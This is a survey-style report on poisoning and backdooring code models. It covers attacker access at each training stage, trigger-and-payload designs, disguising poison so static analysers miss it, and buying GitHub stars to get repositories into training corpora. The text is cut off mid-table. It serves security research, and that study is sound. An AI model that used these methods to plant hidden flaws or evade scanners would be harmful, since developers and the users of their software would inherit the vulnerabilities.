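# Data poisoning of code models and manipulation of training through user feedback

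## How code models are trained and where an attacker can reach them

Data poisoning means changing what a machine-learning model learns by placing crafted examples in its training data. Code models are language models that complete, write and edit software. They are exposed to poisoning because much of their training text comes from public repositories, which anyone can publish. Some companies also retrain their models on users' ratings and reactions, so an attacker can influence training just by using the product. In both cases, the attacker usually wants the model to write code with a security flaw in somebody else's project.

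Suppose a developer is writing a Python program that fetches data from a web server. The program should first check the server's certificate, a signed file that ties the server to its name, and the usual Python library for web requests does this by default. The developer's completion tool suggests a line with an extra argument that turns the check off. The program still runs, so the developer accepts the line. Anyone able to intercept the connection can now pose as the server. The tool suggested the line because its maker trained it on files that someone had published, in which that line follows a certain comment.

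Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, and their results appear later. The flaw suits an attacker because a reviewer has probably seen the line before. Of 4,019 public Python files that make such requests, 427 already switch the check off.

### The stages of training

Developers train a code model in stages, and different people supply the data for each. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. To build the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next, Alibaba's Qwen team took a general pretrained model and continued pretraining it on trillions of tokens (Qwen, 2026). The data included source code from GitHub in 370 programming languages, pull requests (changes that contributors propose to a project), code reviews, and web pages from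 Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Code grouped by whole repository came to about 600 billion tokens. The owner of any repository in that corpus controls the entire text of an example, including the code, comments and file names, and the corpus is too large for any team to read.

A repository's owner has less control over whether it is selected for training. Developers often choose repositories by their stars, the number of GitHub users who have marked a project as a favourite. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), which presented the first attack on code completers, noted that 600 stars were enough to place a project among the top 5,000 Python repositories and that several online services sold stars. The author of a web page is equally free to choose its text but less certain what reaches the model, because developers may have the text rewritten first. Qwen,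 for example, had another model rewrite web documents into clean, uniform text before training on them.

The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model trains on pairs of a request and a good answer. Qwen used in-house data, recordings of coding agents (models that run commands and edit files on their own) whose work had passed checks, and questions and answers grounded in documentation, filtered for correctness and security. An outsider has little access to a dataset like that. Improta (2025) points out in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* that other practitioners often gather their pairs from GitHub without much inspection, or download a finished dataset from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Whoever published such a dataset controlled both the requests and the answers.

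*Preference tuning* trains the model to favour outputs that people rated higher. Some developers first train a separate reward model to predict the ratings, while others train on the ratings directly. An example at this stage consists of a prompt, one or more answers, and a label that records which answer was better or whether a single answer was good. A paid rater controls only the label, but a supplier who sells or publishes a finished comparison set controls the whole example. Qwen automated this step by having its own models write several answers to each request and a judge model rank them.

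In *reinforcement learning on tasks*, the model attempts programming problems and earns a reward when its solution passes tests. The Qwen team took many of these problems from public pull requests, splitting each into the broken code, the fix and the tests, and made roughly 800,000 more by inserting bugs into existing projects. A contributor whose pull request was used therefore supplied the problem and part of the test for success, while the model wrote every attempted answer. In principle, a contributor could use this to get careless code rewarded. The Qwen team screens the tasks automatically, and on some of them it rewards secure code as well as working code.

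The last stage, which only some products have, is *retraining on usage data*. Explicit feedback is a rating a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a signal the company reads from behaviour, such as whether the user keeps or deletes a suggestion. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own models, turns user reactions into rewards and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, meaning that the version being trained also generated the data.

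An ordinary user of such a product chooses the prompt and rates the answer, but the model generates the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies this unprivileged attacker, who has no access to the training system and cannot edit a response. The attacker can therefore reward a bad answer only if the model first produces it. Earlier work on poisoned preference data typically assumed an attacker who wrote both the question and the answer.

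An attacker can also bypass the data and train or edit a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This is called *model poisoning*, and it requires more access than data poisoning. Schuster and colleagues had in mind someone who controls the editor plugin that hosts a model or the cloud server that trains it. They observed that source-control systems attribute each line of production code to a named developer but typically keep no such history for weights. Redistribution of models matters more now that companies build on each other's models, because a company that does this has to trust training it did not carry out. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and added further pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nothing suggests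 that anyone tampered with those weights.

| Attacker | Stage within reach | What the attacker controls | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a public repository | Pretraining; fine-tuning sets gathered from GitHub | The whole text of each file | Selection, filtering, the rest of the data |
| Author of a web page | Pretraining | The whole page, until the developer rewrites it | Selection and rewriting |
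| Publisher of a fine-tuning set | Supervised fine-tuning | Request and answer | The training procedure |
| Supplier of a comparison set | Preference tuning | Prompt, answers and label | The training procedure |
| Paid rater | Preference tuning | The label | Prompt and answers |
| Author of a pull request | Reinforcement learning on tasks; pretraining | The problem, the proposed fix and some of the tests | The model's attempts |
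| Ordinary user (unprivileged attacker) | Preference tuning; retraining on usage data | Prompt and label | The text of the answer |
| Someone who hosts or redistributes weights | After any stage | The weights themselves | Any training that the recipient adds later |

A repository owner has complete control over the text of an example and needs nobody's permission. An ordinary user has equally easy access but can act only through what the model writes.

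### Poisoning, backdoors and how to count them

An attacker who fills the training data with junk can make a model worse at everything, but the developer has a fair chance of noticing because the model's test scores fall. Targeted poisoning leaves most behaviour unchanged and alters the output only in circumstances the attacker picks, so a good score on a standard benchmark is no evidence that a model is free of it. For this reason, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists clean performance, meaning how well the model still does on ordinary inputs, alongside attack success as a measure of an attack.

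A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen *trigger* is present, such as a phrase in a comment, a kind of function call or a file path. The *payload*, which some papers call the bait, is the output the attacker wants, such as the request line with the certificate check turned off. Backdoors are one form of targeted poisoning. Improta studies another, in which the attacker replaces the secure code in a training pair with insecure code that has the same function and leaves the description unchanged. This attack uses no special marker, and the model learns to answer requests of that sort with insecure code.

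A *selective vulnerability* is a security flaw that a model writes only for certain users or projects, or under certain conditions. Schuster and colleagues use "targeted" only for attacks of this kind, aimed at one repository or developer. This report uses the wider sense that is now common, in which the attacker chooses what the model outputs and when.

In the certificate experiment, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen, a small Salesforce code model with 350 million parameters, on 80,000 Python files. Of these, 160 were part of the attack: 140 contained the trigger and the payload, and 20 were the unaltered originals, included for contrast. The *poison count* is therefore 160, and the *poison rate*, the poison's share of the training data, is 160 divided by 80,000, or 0.2%. If the researchers had trained on all of the roughly 1.08 million files they had collected, with the same 160 among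 them, the count would have stayed the same and the rate would have fallen to about 0.015%.

The researchers cut off each of 40 files just before the security-relevant code and asked the model for ten continuations of each, 400 in all. With the trigger present, a model poisoned with the simplest version of the attack produced the payload in an average of 157 continuations across three passes over the training data. The *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model produces the payload, was therefore about 39%. Without the trigger, the same model produced the payload in about 16 continuations, or 4%.

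Such a figure depends on the unit counted and the trigger chosen. Counted by file, the same runs give 75% instead of 39%, because 30 of the 40 triggered files drew at least one insecure continuation. When Yan and colleagues used the ordinary line that imports the request library as the trigger, success fell to about 10%. They attribute the drop to the more than 700 clean files in the training set that probably contained the same line and weakened the association. A rare trigger is easier to teach, but a victim is less likely to type it by chance.

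*Prompt injection* is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads while it works, such as a web page or a bug report. It does not change the weights, so a new session without that text behaves normally, whereas poisoned weights carry the behaviour into every session for every user of that version.

Text in a model's context can also change the code it writes, even if the text contains no instructions. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project followed a secure or an insecure pattern. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. For the agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, it dropped from 91%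 to 42%. When asked afterwards to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so inability to recognise it explains only part of the result. The experiment did not alter the models' weights. Insecure code in an agent's output is therefore weak evidence of poisoned training until someone has checked what the agent read.

### The baseline: insecure code from unpoisoned models

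Code models write insecure code without any attacker's help. An attack therefore has to show a rise over a baseline:

rise = payload rate of the poisoned model on triggered inputs − payload rate of a clean model on the same inputs

The 4% in the certificate experiment was measured on the poisoned model with the trigger removed, so it shows how well the trigger confines the behaviour. It is not the second term of the formula, which requires a model trained without the poisoned data.

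Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives a recent estimate of how often models write insecure code in general. Veracode tested 11 new models on 80 tasks, and about 44% of the tests produced code with a known vulnerability. The average pass rate of 56% is almost the same as the 55% in its first report, and the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Veracode sells code-security services and so benefits from reporting a high rate of insecure code, but others have found similar rates. In *Broken by Default* (2026), seven mostly older models produced vulnerable code on 48.4% to 62.4% of 500 prompts, with a mean of 55.8%.

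Harder tasks give worse results. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and never mentioned security in the instructions. Six frontier agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the strongest, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. The researchers deliberately favoured difficult cases, so this figure is weak evidence about everyday programming. Schreiber and Tippe examined more ordinary code, 7,703 files in public repositories whose authors credited an AI tool. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that they found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the Python files, the highest rate of any language they studied. Many of the files presumably involve no security decision, and the count leaves out weaknesses that can't be detected. For short tasks that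 do involve a security decision, a little under half is a fair figure for 2026.

In the audit by Wu and colleagues, security experts read 120 failed attempts, 20 per model, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Flaws in public code thus already pass through training into new programs by accident, and a poisoner deliberately uses the same path.

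The baseline also depends on how the request is worded. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by about one percentage point. Since Sun and colleagues found that nearby code also has an effect, experimenters must give the clean and poisoned models identical prompts in identical projects. Otherwise they may attribute to the poison a difference caused by the prompt or the nearby code.

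The type of flaw matters as much. In Veracode's tests, models avoided SQL injection, in which hostile input rewrites a database query, 83% of the time, but avoided cross-site scripting, in which hostile input runs as code in another visitor's browser, only 15% of the time. A poisoner who taught a model to write cross-site scripting flaws on tasks like these could raise the flaw rate by at most 15 percentage points.

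## 2020–2021: the first poisoned code completers

The code completers of 2020 did much less than today's coding agents. As a developer typed, they predicted the next name or value and showed a short ranked list, usually of five suggestions. In a paper that appeared in 2020 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, Schuster and colleagues tried to change that ranking where the developer's choice affects security. They succeeded with two kinds of model, and in some experiments largely confined the change to the files of a single repository.

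Other researchers had attacked code models, but their attackers also edited the code that the model read, as a malware writer might do to fool a classifier. A completer reads the victim's unfinished program, which the attacker can't edit, so the trigger has to be something the victim types while working normally. For this reason, Schuster and colleagues told their conference audience that the attack was not a backdoor, although it is one under the broader definition given earlier.

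### Three insecure choices

The researchers tested three payloads, each a single name or number in a line the developer has to write anyway. The program runs normally with any of them.

One is an encryption mode called ECB. Ciphers such as AES encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, and the programmer picks a mode that determines how the cipher handles a sequence of blocks. ECB encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of data are still identical after encryption, and someone without the key can see where the data repeat. The secure alternative in these experiments was usually CBC, which mixes each block with the one before it.

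Another payload is SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects connections between computers. An attacker positioned between the two ends of an SSLv3 connection can steal web credentials. The option looks harmless because its name resembles "SSLv23", which was then the most common choice in Python code. Despite its name, SSLv23 allows only the newer TLS versions. SSLv3 was also the default in some parts of Python's own library until 2016.

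The last payload is a low iteration count in password-based encryption. A program that turns a password into an encryption key runs a hash function many times, which slows down an attacker trying likely passwords. With a count of one, each guess takes very little computation. The paper cites a minimum of 1,000, which comes from a 2010 US government recommendation.

As with the certificate check, programmers already made all three mistakes without any attacker, which is partly why the researchers chose them.

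### How the attack works

The attacker first chooses the payload and, for a selective attack, a secure option that fits in the same place. They then search a large collection of public code for triggers, which are lines where developers make that choice, such as every line that sets an encryption mode. The attacker needs to know only a few coarse facts about the design of the victim's model, such as whether it reads comments, and can learn them by using the product.

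An attacker who targets one victim also needs text that identifies the victim's files. This could be a company's copyright notice at the top of its files, a developer's signature, or the names of the project's own modules, which most of its files load. The researchers' program collected names and short passages from the first 15% of each target file, since a completer uses only the text before the cursor. It discarded any that also occurred in a random sample of other projects, then repeatedly picked the one that appeared in the most files not yet covered. In one project, a line naming the author appeared in 92% of the files.

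This worked for many projects but not all. The researchers tested it on more than 200 repositories with over ten files each. Three features were enough to cover more than half the files in about 60% of the repositories if comments counted, and in about 50% if they didn't. False matches were rare. For almost every project, fewer than 1% of 1,000 files drawn from other repositories contained any of its features.

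The attacker then writes the poison, starting from ordinary code files. A *bad example* contains the identifying text, followed by a trigger line completed with the insecure option. A *good example* has a trigger line completed with the secure option and lacks the identifying text. The researchers made both from the same original files and put the trigger line in the same position. Bad examples alone would have taught the model that the insecure option follows the trigger everywhere. With the good examples added, the trigger line no longer predicts which option comes next, and the identifying text does. To reduce its errors on the whole set, the model has to learn the condition:

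- identifying text present, then trigger: insecure option
- identifying text absent, then trigger: secure option

The good examples also train the model to suggest the secure option to everyone else, so a well-executed attack can leave other users with safer suggestions than before. Anyone who tested the model on ordinary projects would find nothing wrong with its encryption suggestions.

When the payload is one option from a software module, the attacker also adds *neutral examples*, which use the module's other functions and settings normally. Without them, the model might suggest the insecure option whenever a developer mentioned the module, which would make the model noticeably worse at ordinary work.

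### The models and the training data

One of the two models was a reimplementation of Pythia, a code completer that Microsoft had deployed in an extension to its Visual Studio Code editor. *Pythia* (Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one element at a time and carries a summary forward. The model reads a program as a tree of grammatical elements, ignores comments, and predicts only which method or setting of an object comes next. It can't suggest a number, so the researchers could not test the iteration-count payload on it.

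The other model was a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with just over 100 million parameters. Its input was raw text, including comments, and several completion products of the time used its design. Each model took 12 to 15 hours to train on a single graphics card.

Schuster and colleagues took the 3,400 Python repositories with the most stars in a 2020 archive of GitHub, trained on 2,800 of them, and kept 600 for validation and testing. The developer's actual choice was among the top five suggestions 92.7% of the time for an unpoisoned GPT-2 and 88.5% of the time for an unpoisoned Pythia.

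Most of the poison sets had 800 bad examples, plus 800 good and 800 neutral ones where the attack required them, for a total of 800 to 2,400 files. Selective data poisoning of GPT-2 used 3,000 bad and 3,000 good examples, with the identifying text repeated many times in each bad one.

### The basicRAT case

The paper's clearest demonstration concerns basicRAT, a small research program that lets one computer control another remotely. It encrypts its messages with AES in CBC mode. Using a program they wrote, the researchers found that basicRAT's files open with a distinctive arrangement of comment lines. About 0.1% of randomly sampled files share that arrangement, and about 2% of the repositories in the training corpus contain code that sets an AES mode. The researchers multiplied these two rates to estimate that the attack would affect about two files outside basicRAT per 100,000 repositories.

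In this model-poisoning attack, the researchers took a GPT-2 completer already trained on clean data and trained it further on the poison set alone. At the place where basicRAT first sets the encryption mode, the model originally gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8%. After the attack, it gave CBC 0.0% and ECB 100.0%. basicRAT sets the mode again in its decryption function, where the model tends to repeat the developer's earlier choice, so a developer who accepted the first bad suggestion would probably use ECB in both places.

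In other projects, the average probability of ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. That average covers only four files, because the researchers found no others in their test set that came from outside the targeted projects and chose an encryption mode. The model's general top-five accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 91.6%.

Two other cases had similar results. In a program that downloads music, the probability of ECB rose from 3.8% to 100%. In Remi, a library for building web interfaces, the probability of SSLv3 rose from 6.0% to 98.2%, while in four files from other projects it fell from 12.4% to 0.7%. An anonymous reviewer noticed that basicRAT and the music program misused encryption in other ways even without an attack.

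### Model poisoning and data poisoning compared

For a larger test, the researchers took files from ten repositories and inserted lines that make a security choice. They measured how often the model's top suggestion was the insecure option, before and after the attack. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the rate before the attack.

| Model and insecure option | Model poisoning: targeted files | Model poisoning: other files | Data poisoning: targeted files | Data poisoning: other files |
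|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0.0% → 73.6% | 0.0% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 49.5% | 0.0% → 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 3.4% → 69.6% | 3.0% → 0.8% | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| GPT-2, few iterations | 0.8% → 71.5% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% → 27.3% | 0.0% → 0.8% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0% → 58.2% | 0.0% → 3.3% | 0.0% → 96.7% | 0.0% → 11.7% |

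An attacker who could retrain GPT-2 made it rank the insecure option first about 70% of the time in the targeted files and less than 1% of the time elsewhere.

Data poisoning is a more realistic threat than model poisoning because any repository owner can attempt it, but its results were weaker. The researchers added the poison to the 2,800 repositories and trained new models from scratch. GPT-2 then ranked the insecure option first in 38% to 50% of cases in the targeted files and in 22% to 25% of cases in other files. That is about twice as often in the targeted files, but the attack was hardly selective, and far more people could notice the flaw. The paper's abstract describes both forms of attack together, but the near-perfect targeting in its case studies comes from model poisoning.

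A likely reason for the leak is that data poisoning trained the model less on the link between the identifying text and the security choice. Every training step in model poisoning concerned that choice, whereas in data poisoning GPT-2 passed over the corpus once and learned to predict every token in every file, and the security choices were a tiny part of that. The SSLv3 result for Pythia is consistent with this explanation, since Pythia made 30 passes over its data and the attack reached 96.7% in the targeted files against 11.7% elsewhere. But Pythia never learned to rank ECB first under data poisoning, so more passes can't be the whole explanation. Each percentage also rests on only three repositories, because the researchers used nine for targeted data poisoning and assigned one payload to each.

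An attacker who doesn't need to single out particular victims has an easier job. When the researchers left out the identifying text and put the poison for all three payloads into one corpus, GPT-2 ranked ECB first in 100% of test cases, SSLv3 in 90.5% and a low iteration count in 77.4%. Several attacks can evidently succeed in a single training run. Pythia was less affected, ranking ECB first in 0% of cases and SSLv3 in 39.5%.

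Schuster and colleagues also report that the attacked models nearly always included the insecure option in their top five suggestions. For GPT-2, this is weak evidence of the attack's effect, because a clean model already did so in 88% to 100% of cases. The attack changed the option's position in the list and the confidence the tool displayed beside it.

Data poisoning barely changed general accuracy. The poisoned GPT-2 models scored between 92.6% and 92.9%, against 92.7% for the clean one. But when the researchers tested suggestions for *other* settings from the same encryption and SSL modules, the share of correct first suggestions fell from 60% to 50% for AES and from 41% to 29% for SSL. In the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, for which they had left out the neutral examples, the share fell from 21% to zero.

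### Stars as a route into the corpus

The researchers added the poison to their own copy of the corpus, so they did not test whether an outsider could get it there. An owner whose repository is already in the corpus only needs to add files. Anyone else must first get a repository selected, which in 2020 mostly meant having enough stars. Microsoft, for instance, had trained Pythia on the 2,700 most-starred Python projects.

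Stars are cheap, and the trade in them is large. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, found sellers asking between $0.10 and $2.00 per star in July 2024, so the 600 stars mentioned earlier would cost between $60 and $1,200. They searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that star projects in suspicious patterns, and counted about six million suspected fake stars. Of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024, one in six showed signs of a purchased campaign.

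Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, bought 50 stars for each of 25 repositories of new Python packages in May 2023, and the sellers delivered them within days. The stars had no detectable effect on downloads of the packages. That is reassuring about malware, which someone has to install, but a poisoner needs only a high star count on the day a company collects its training data.

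Keeping a repository online until that day is harder. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories that He and colleagues had flagged were gone from GitHub, and 84% had been active for fewer than ten days. Most appear to have been bait for malware, posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, which GitHub has good reason to remove. A repository of ordinary, working code with a poor choice of encryption mode would presumably attract less attention. The study contains no evidence that anyone has bought stars to poison a model.

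Developers of code models have since found reasons to rely less on stars. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that keeping only repositories with at least five stars removed more than 60% of the training data and lowered scores on programming problems by 3% to 6%. The gap appeared early in training, which suggests that the starred code was less useful and not just less plentiful. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) still used stars to decide which of several near-identical files to keep. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance collected 74 million code changes from 140,000 repositories, each with at least 100 stars, 10 forks (copies made by other users), 100 recorded changes and 100 days of maintenance. The last condition would exclude most of the short-lived repositories that He and colleagues found, but an attacker willing to wait could meet it.

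Dropping the star requirement leaves the route open and removes the only obstacle an unknown repository faced. The size of the corpus then provides most of the model's protection. The corpus described in *UltraData-Code* (2026) draws on about 85 million repositories after screening, some 30,000 times as many as the 2,800 of 2020, and any one owner's files are a far smaller share of it.

### Limits of the result

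The experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, and the task was narrow. The model filled in one name or number, and for ECB and SSLv3 the test software had already removed every suggestion that wasn't a valid setting of the relevant module. Moving one of so few candidates to the top is easier than getting a model to write a flawed function from scratch. Researchers have since planted backdoors in language models with billions of parameters and studied broader tasks. In the certificate experiment, the poisoned model wrote whole continuations of a file, and Improta studied models that write code from a description in ordinary language.

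The small corpus is a harder problem. If the attacker had put all the poisoned files in one repository, only 1.5% of the repositories in the corpus would have been as large. About 2% of repositories contained code that chose an AES mode, so there was also little clean code to counteract the poison. Yan and colleagues used a smaller dose, but their dataset was also limited. The 2020 experiments could not determine whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned files or a fixed share of the data, a distinction that matters a great deal at the scale of *UltraData-Code*.

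The tests of targeted attacks also somewhat favored the attacker. Schuster and colleagues chose target repositories that a few features could identify, and they extracted those features from the same files they used to test the attack. A real attacker would have only an older version of the project and would have to hope that new files kept the same headers and module names. The attacker could reasonably expect a copyright notice to stay the same, but one programmer's habits are more likely to change.

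The study also did not test how developers respond to the model's suggestions. It measured only what the model suggests, and whether a suggestion leads to a flaw in a finished program depends on the developer. The researchers' slides cited earlier studies in which developers copied insecure code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Those studies make it plausible that developers would accept insecure suggestions, but they don't show how often.

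The defences the researchers tried either discarded a good deal of legitimate code or made the model less accurate. But every bad example visibly contained the insecure option, so a developer who knew which option to look for could search the training data for it.

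## 2022–2024: poisoned code that scanners do not flag

A company can filter plainly insecure code out of its training files by running a static analyser over them and discarding whatever it flags. This can also remove poisoned code like that of 2020.

Static analysers such as Semgrep and CodeQL examine a program without running it. They break source code into its grammatical parts and compare these with rules that describe known mistakes, such as a call to a particular function with a particular setting. Some rules also follow data through the program and report a risky call only if a user's input can reach it. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested static analysis against plainly written poison. A rule already in Semgrep's public collection identified all the poisoned files for the flaw they checked.

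But a rule covers only a mistake that somebody has already described. Analysers also tend to skip comments and *docstrings*, the quoted passages that explain what Python code does, because the computer doesn't execute them. Most language models are trained on them, however, and earlier research had found that comments help models learn to suggest code. Poison placed there could have affected GPT-2 and later models that read raw text, though not Pythia.

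### Poison in comments

Aghakhani and colleagues at Microsoft and two American universities used this gap in two attacks. The first puts the poisoned example in a docstring, where a defender who knows the payload can still find it with a simple text search. The second, which gave the paper its name, avoids this by keeping part of the payload out of the training data entirely.

The model supplies the missing part by substitution. Suppose a cookbook has a recipe headed "apple" that ends "slice the apple", another headed "pear" that ends "slice the pear", and so on. A reader learns to end a recipe headed "quince" with "slice the quince", even if the book never mentions quinces. A code model learns a similar pattern from the poisoned files, in which a word from earlier in the file reappears in the security-relevant line. In the victim's file, the word in that earlier position is the missing part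 of the payload, and the model copies it.

The researchers tested both attacks, and the plain version for comparison, on CodeGen models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. As in the certificate experiment, they fine-tuned on 80,000 Python files, of which 160, or 0.2%, were poisoned. They tried four flaws in separate runs:

- cross-site scripting
- SQL injection
- path traversal, which lets a user fetch files from outside the intended folder
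- unsafe deserialisation, in which loading a data file can run code hidden inside it

Each flaw had 40 test prompts, again made from cut-off files. A prompt counted as a success if at least one suggestion contained the exact payload. The table gives averages over the four flaws and three passes through the training data.

| Version of the poison | 350M model, 10 suggestions | 350M model, 50 suggestions | 2.7B model, 10 suggestions | 350M model, half the poison rate, 10 suggestions |
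|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 41.88% | 56.88% | 35.42% | 36.25% |
| In docstrings | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.58% | 34.79% |
| Partly hidden | 20.42% | 38.54% | 18.54% | 20.0% |

Moving the poison into docstrings barely reduced the attack's success rate, so what the models learned from docstring text carried over to working code. Hiding part of the payload halved the success rate at ten suggestions per prompt. Plain poison only requires the model to associate a situation with a fixed piece of code, while hidden poison requires it to recognise the situation, find the right word earlier in the file and copy it to the right place. A mistake at any step spoils the payload. At 50 suggestions per prompt, the model got every step right at least once for many more prompts, and the gap between hidden and plain poison narrowed.

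The hidden version also works only if the victim's file contains the missing word. About 98% of the relevant files contained it for cross-site scripting, but only 37% for SQL injection.

These rates are high estimates of the attack's effect. They are for ten suggestions, so a developer who sees only one will encounter the payload less often. The researchers also reported the best result from three settings for how much the model varies its output. Some of the successes would have happened without poison. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model already produced the payload for 12.5% of the path traversal prompts and 2.5% of the SQL injection prompts, and never for the other two flaws. The average across all four was about 4%, so the rate rose by roughly 38 percentage points with plain poison and 17 with hidden poison.

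When the researchers doubled the training set to 160,000 files and kept the same 160 poisoned ones, the attack's success fell only slightly. For path traversal, they also tested 240,000 files and again saw no significant difference. This is early evidence that the number of poisoned files matters more than their share of the training set, though the researchers tested only a threefold change.

Longer training did not help the attacker. In the path traversal runs, success for the hidden version fell from 52.5% after two passes to 17.5% after ten. Cross-site scripting was the hardest flaw to plant. Aghakhani and colleagues think this is because its payload is rare, which makes it harder to get a model to write it. They found it seven times in 18,310 public repositories, compared with 504 times for the path traversal payload.

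Even when these attacks succeed, the model suggests a well-known mistake that a scanner could still flag in the victim's finished program. However, in CodeBreaker, the 2024 project that included the certificate experiment, Yan and colleagues showed that a completion model can learn to suggest vulnerable code that static analysers fail to flag, both in the training data and in the model's suggestions.

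The payload doesn't have to be a security flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model so that it recommends the company's own software libraries over a rival's. The recommended code need not contain anything a security scanner would flag.

### A general form of the attack

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, gave attacks of this kind a common mathematical description. The attacker first chooses a trigger that identifies the victims' files, as in the targeted attacks of 2020. The attacker then picks one token *o* in the trigger and one token *b* in the payload, along with a map *M* from tokens to tokens that satisfies

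*M*(*o*) = *b*

The poisoned files replace *o* with another token *t*, and *b* with *M*(*t*), so the complete payload does not appear in the training data. If the model learns *M* from these substitutes, it will produce *b* when a victim's file contains *o*.

The 2020 attack has a trigger but no map. *TrojanPuzzle* uses the identity map, *M*(*t*) = *t*, which copies the word unchanged, so the attacker can only use payloads that share a token with something the victims already write. Rubel and colleagues could find a suitable trigger for only three of the seven flaws they studied. They add that a preliminary version of *TrojanPuzzle* avoided this problem by inserting a trigger into the victim's prompt, which requires a much more powerful attacker.

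Their own version does not need a shared token. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and their map adds the same fixed vector to every token's vector. In principle, this can connect any trigger to any payload.

Rubel and colleagues first tried the identity map at a poison rate of 0.2%, the rate Aghakhani and colleagues had used. The trigger had a clear effect for one of three flaws, a low iteration count in password hashing. The share of prompts with at least one insecure suggestion among ten rose from 3% without the trigger to 69% with it. For path traversal, one of the easiest flaws to plant in the earlier experiments, the attack had no effect at 0.2% but succeeded at 1%. For SQL injection, it failed even at 2%.

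The choice of trigger may explain part of the disagreement. Aghakhani and colleagues used lines of code that load a library. Rubel and colleagues used common licence and copyright notices, and they suspect that models learn to ignore comments that recur word for word across thousands of files.

The vector map is harder to learn, and the researchers tested it only at a poison rate of 2%. With the trigger present, path traversal appeared in at least one of ten suggestions for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the size of the model. For the ECB encryption mode, the trigger raised this share from 31% to 83% in a model with two billion parameters but had no effect in one with six billion. It had little effect on cross-site scripting or the low iteration count in any model. One poisoned file in every 50 is a high proportion, so the vector map mainly threatens small fine-tuning sets.

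The disguise worked well. Rubel and colleagues ran Semgrep on seven sets of 2,800 poisoned files each. When the payload was written plainly, Semgrep flagged most of the files in six sets and about 40% in the seventh, where the rule flags a risky call only if a user's input reaches it. When the payload was disguised, Semgrep flagged no files in five sets and 80 in each of the other two. Those 80 were all copies of a single file that had contained a flagged pattern before the researchers changed it.

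The substitution often leaves disguised files referring to functions or settings that don't exist. A check for such names might find some of the poisoned files, but Semgrep's rules for insecure code don't include one.

### Whether developers notice

Aghakhani and colleagues assumed that developers would accept planted suggestions with little checking, and cited an earlier study in which people with a coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption with tools the researchers had poisoned themselves.

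They began with an online survey of 238 people, mostly computer science students, of whom 83% had worked as paid programmers. About half said they often or always trusted tools that complete code as they type, but only 12% said the same of tools that write code from a description. People mostly based their trust or distrust on whether a tool's code worked, and only three mentioned security as a reason for distrust. In a short quiz with two code samples, 8.4% found the vulnerable lines in both.

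For the laboratory study, the researchers recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' experience. Twelve worked mainly in security. Ten developers used a poisoned code completer, ten used a poisoned generator that wrote code from a description, and ten had no AI tool but could search the web. Nobody used ChatGPT, although the paper's title mentions it. Both tools ran on a CodeGen model with about six billion parameters, which the researchers had poisoned with the *TrojanPuzzle* method and built into a popular editor. They did not tell the developers about the poisoning.

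Each developer wrote three short Python programs: one to encrypt social security numbers, one to look up students in a database, and one to find a website's internet address by running a system command. The planted flaws in the encryption task were ECB mode and a key written into the program, where anyone who reads the code can find it. The database task carried a risk of SQL injection, and the last task carried a risk of command injection, in which hostile input runs as a command on the computer. The table gives the share of developers whose finished code had each flaw and, in brackets, the share who got it by accepting the planted suggestion.

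| Flaw | Poisoned generator | Poisoned completer | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
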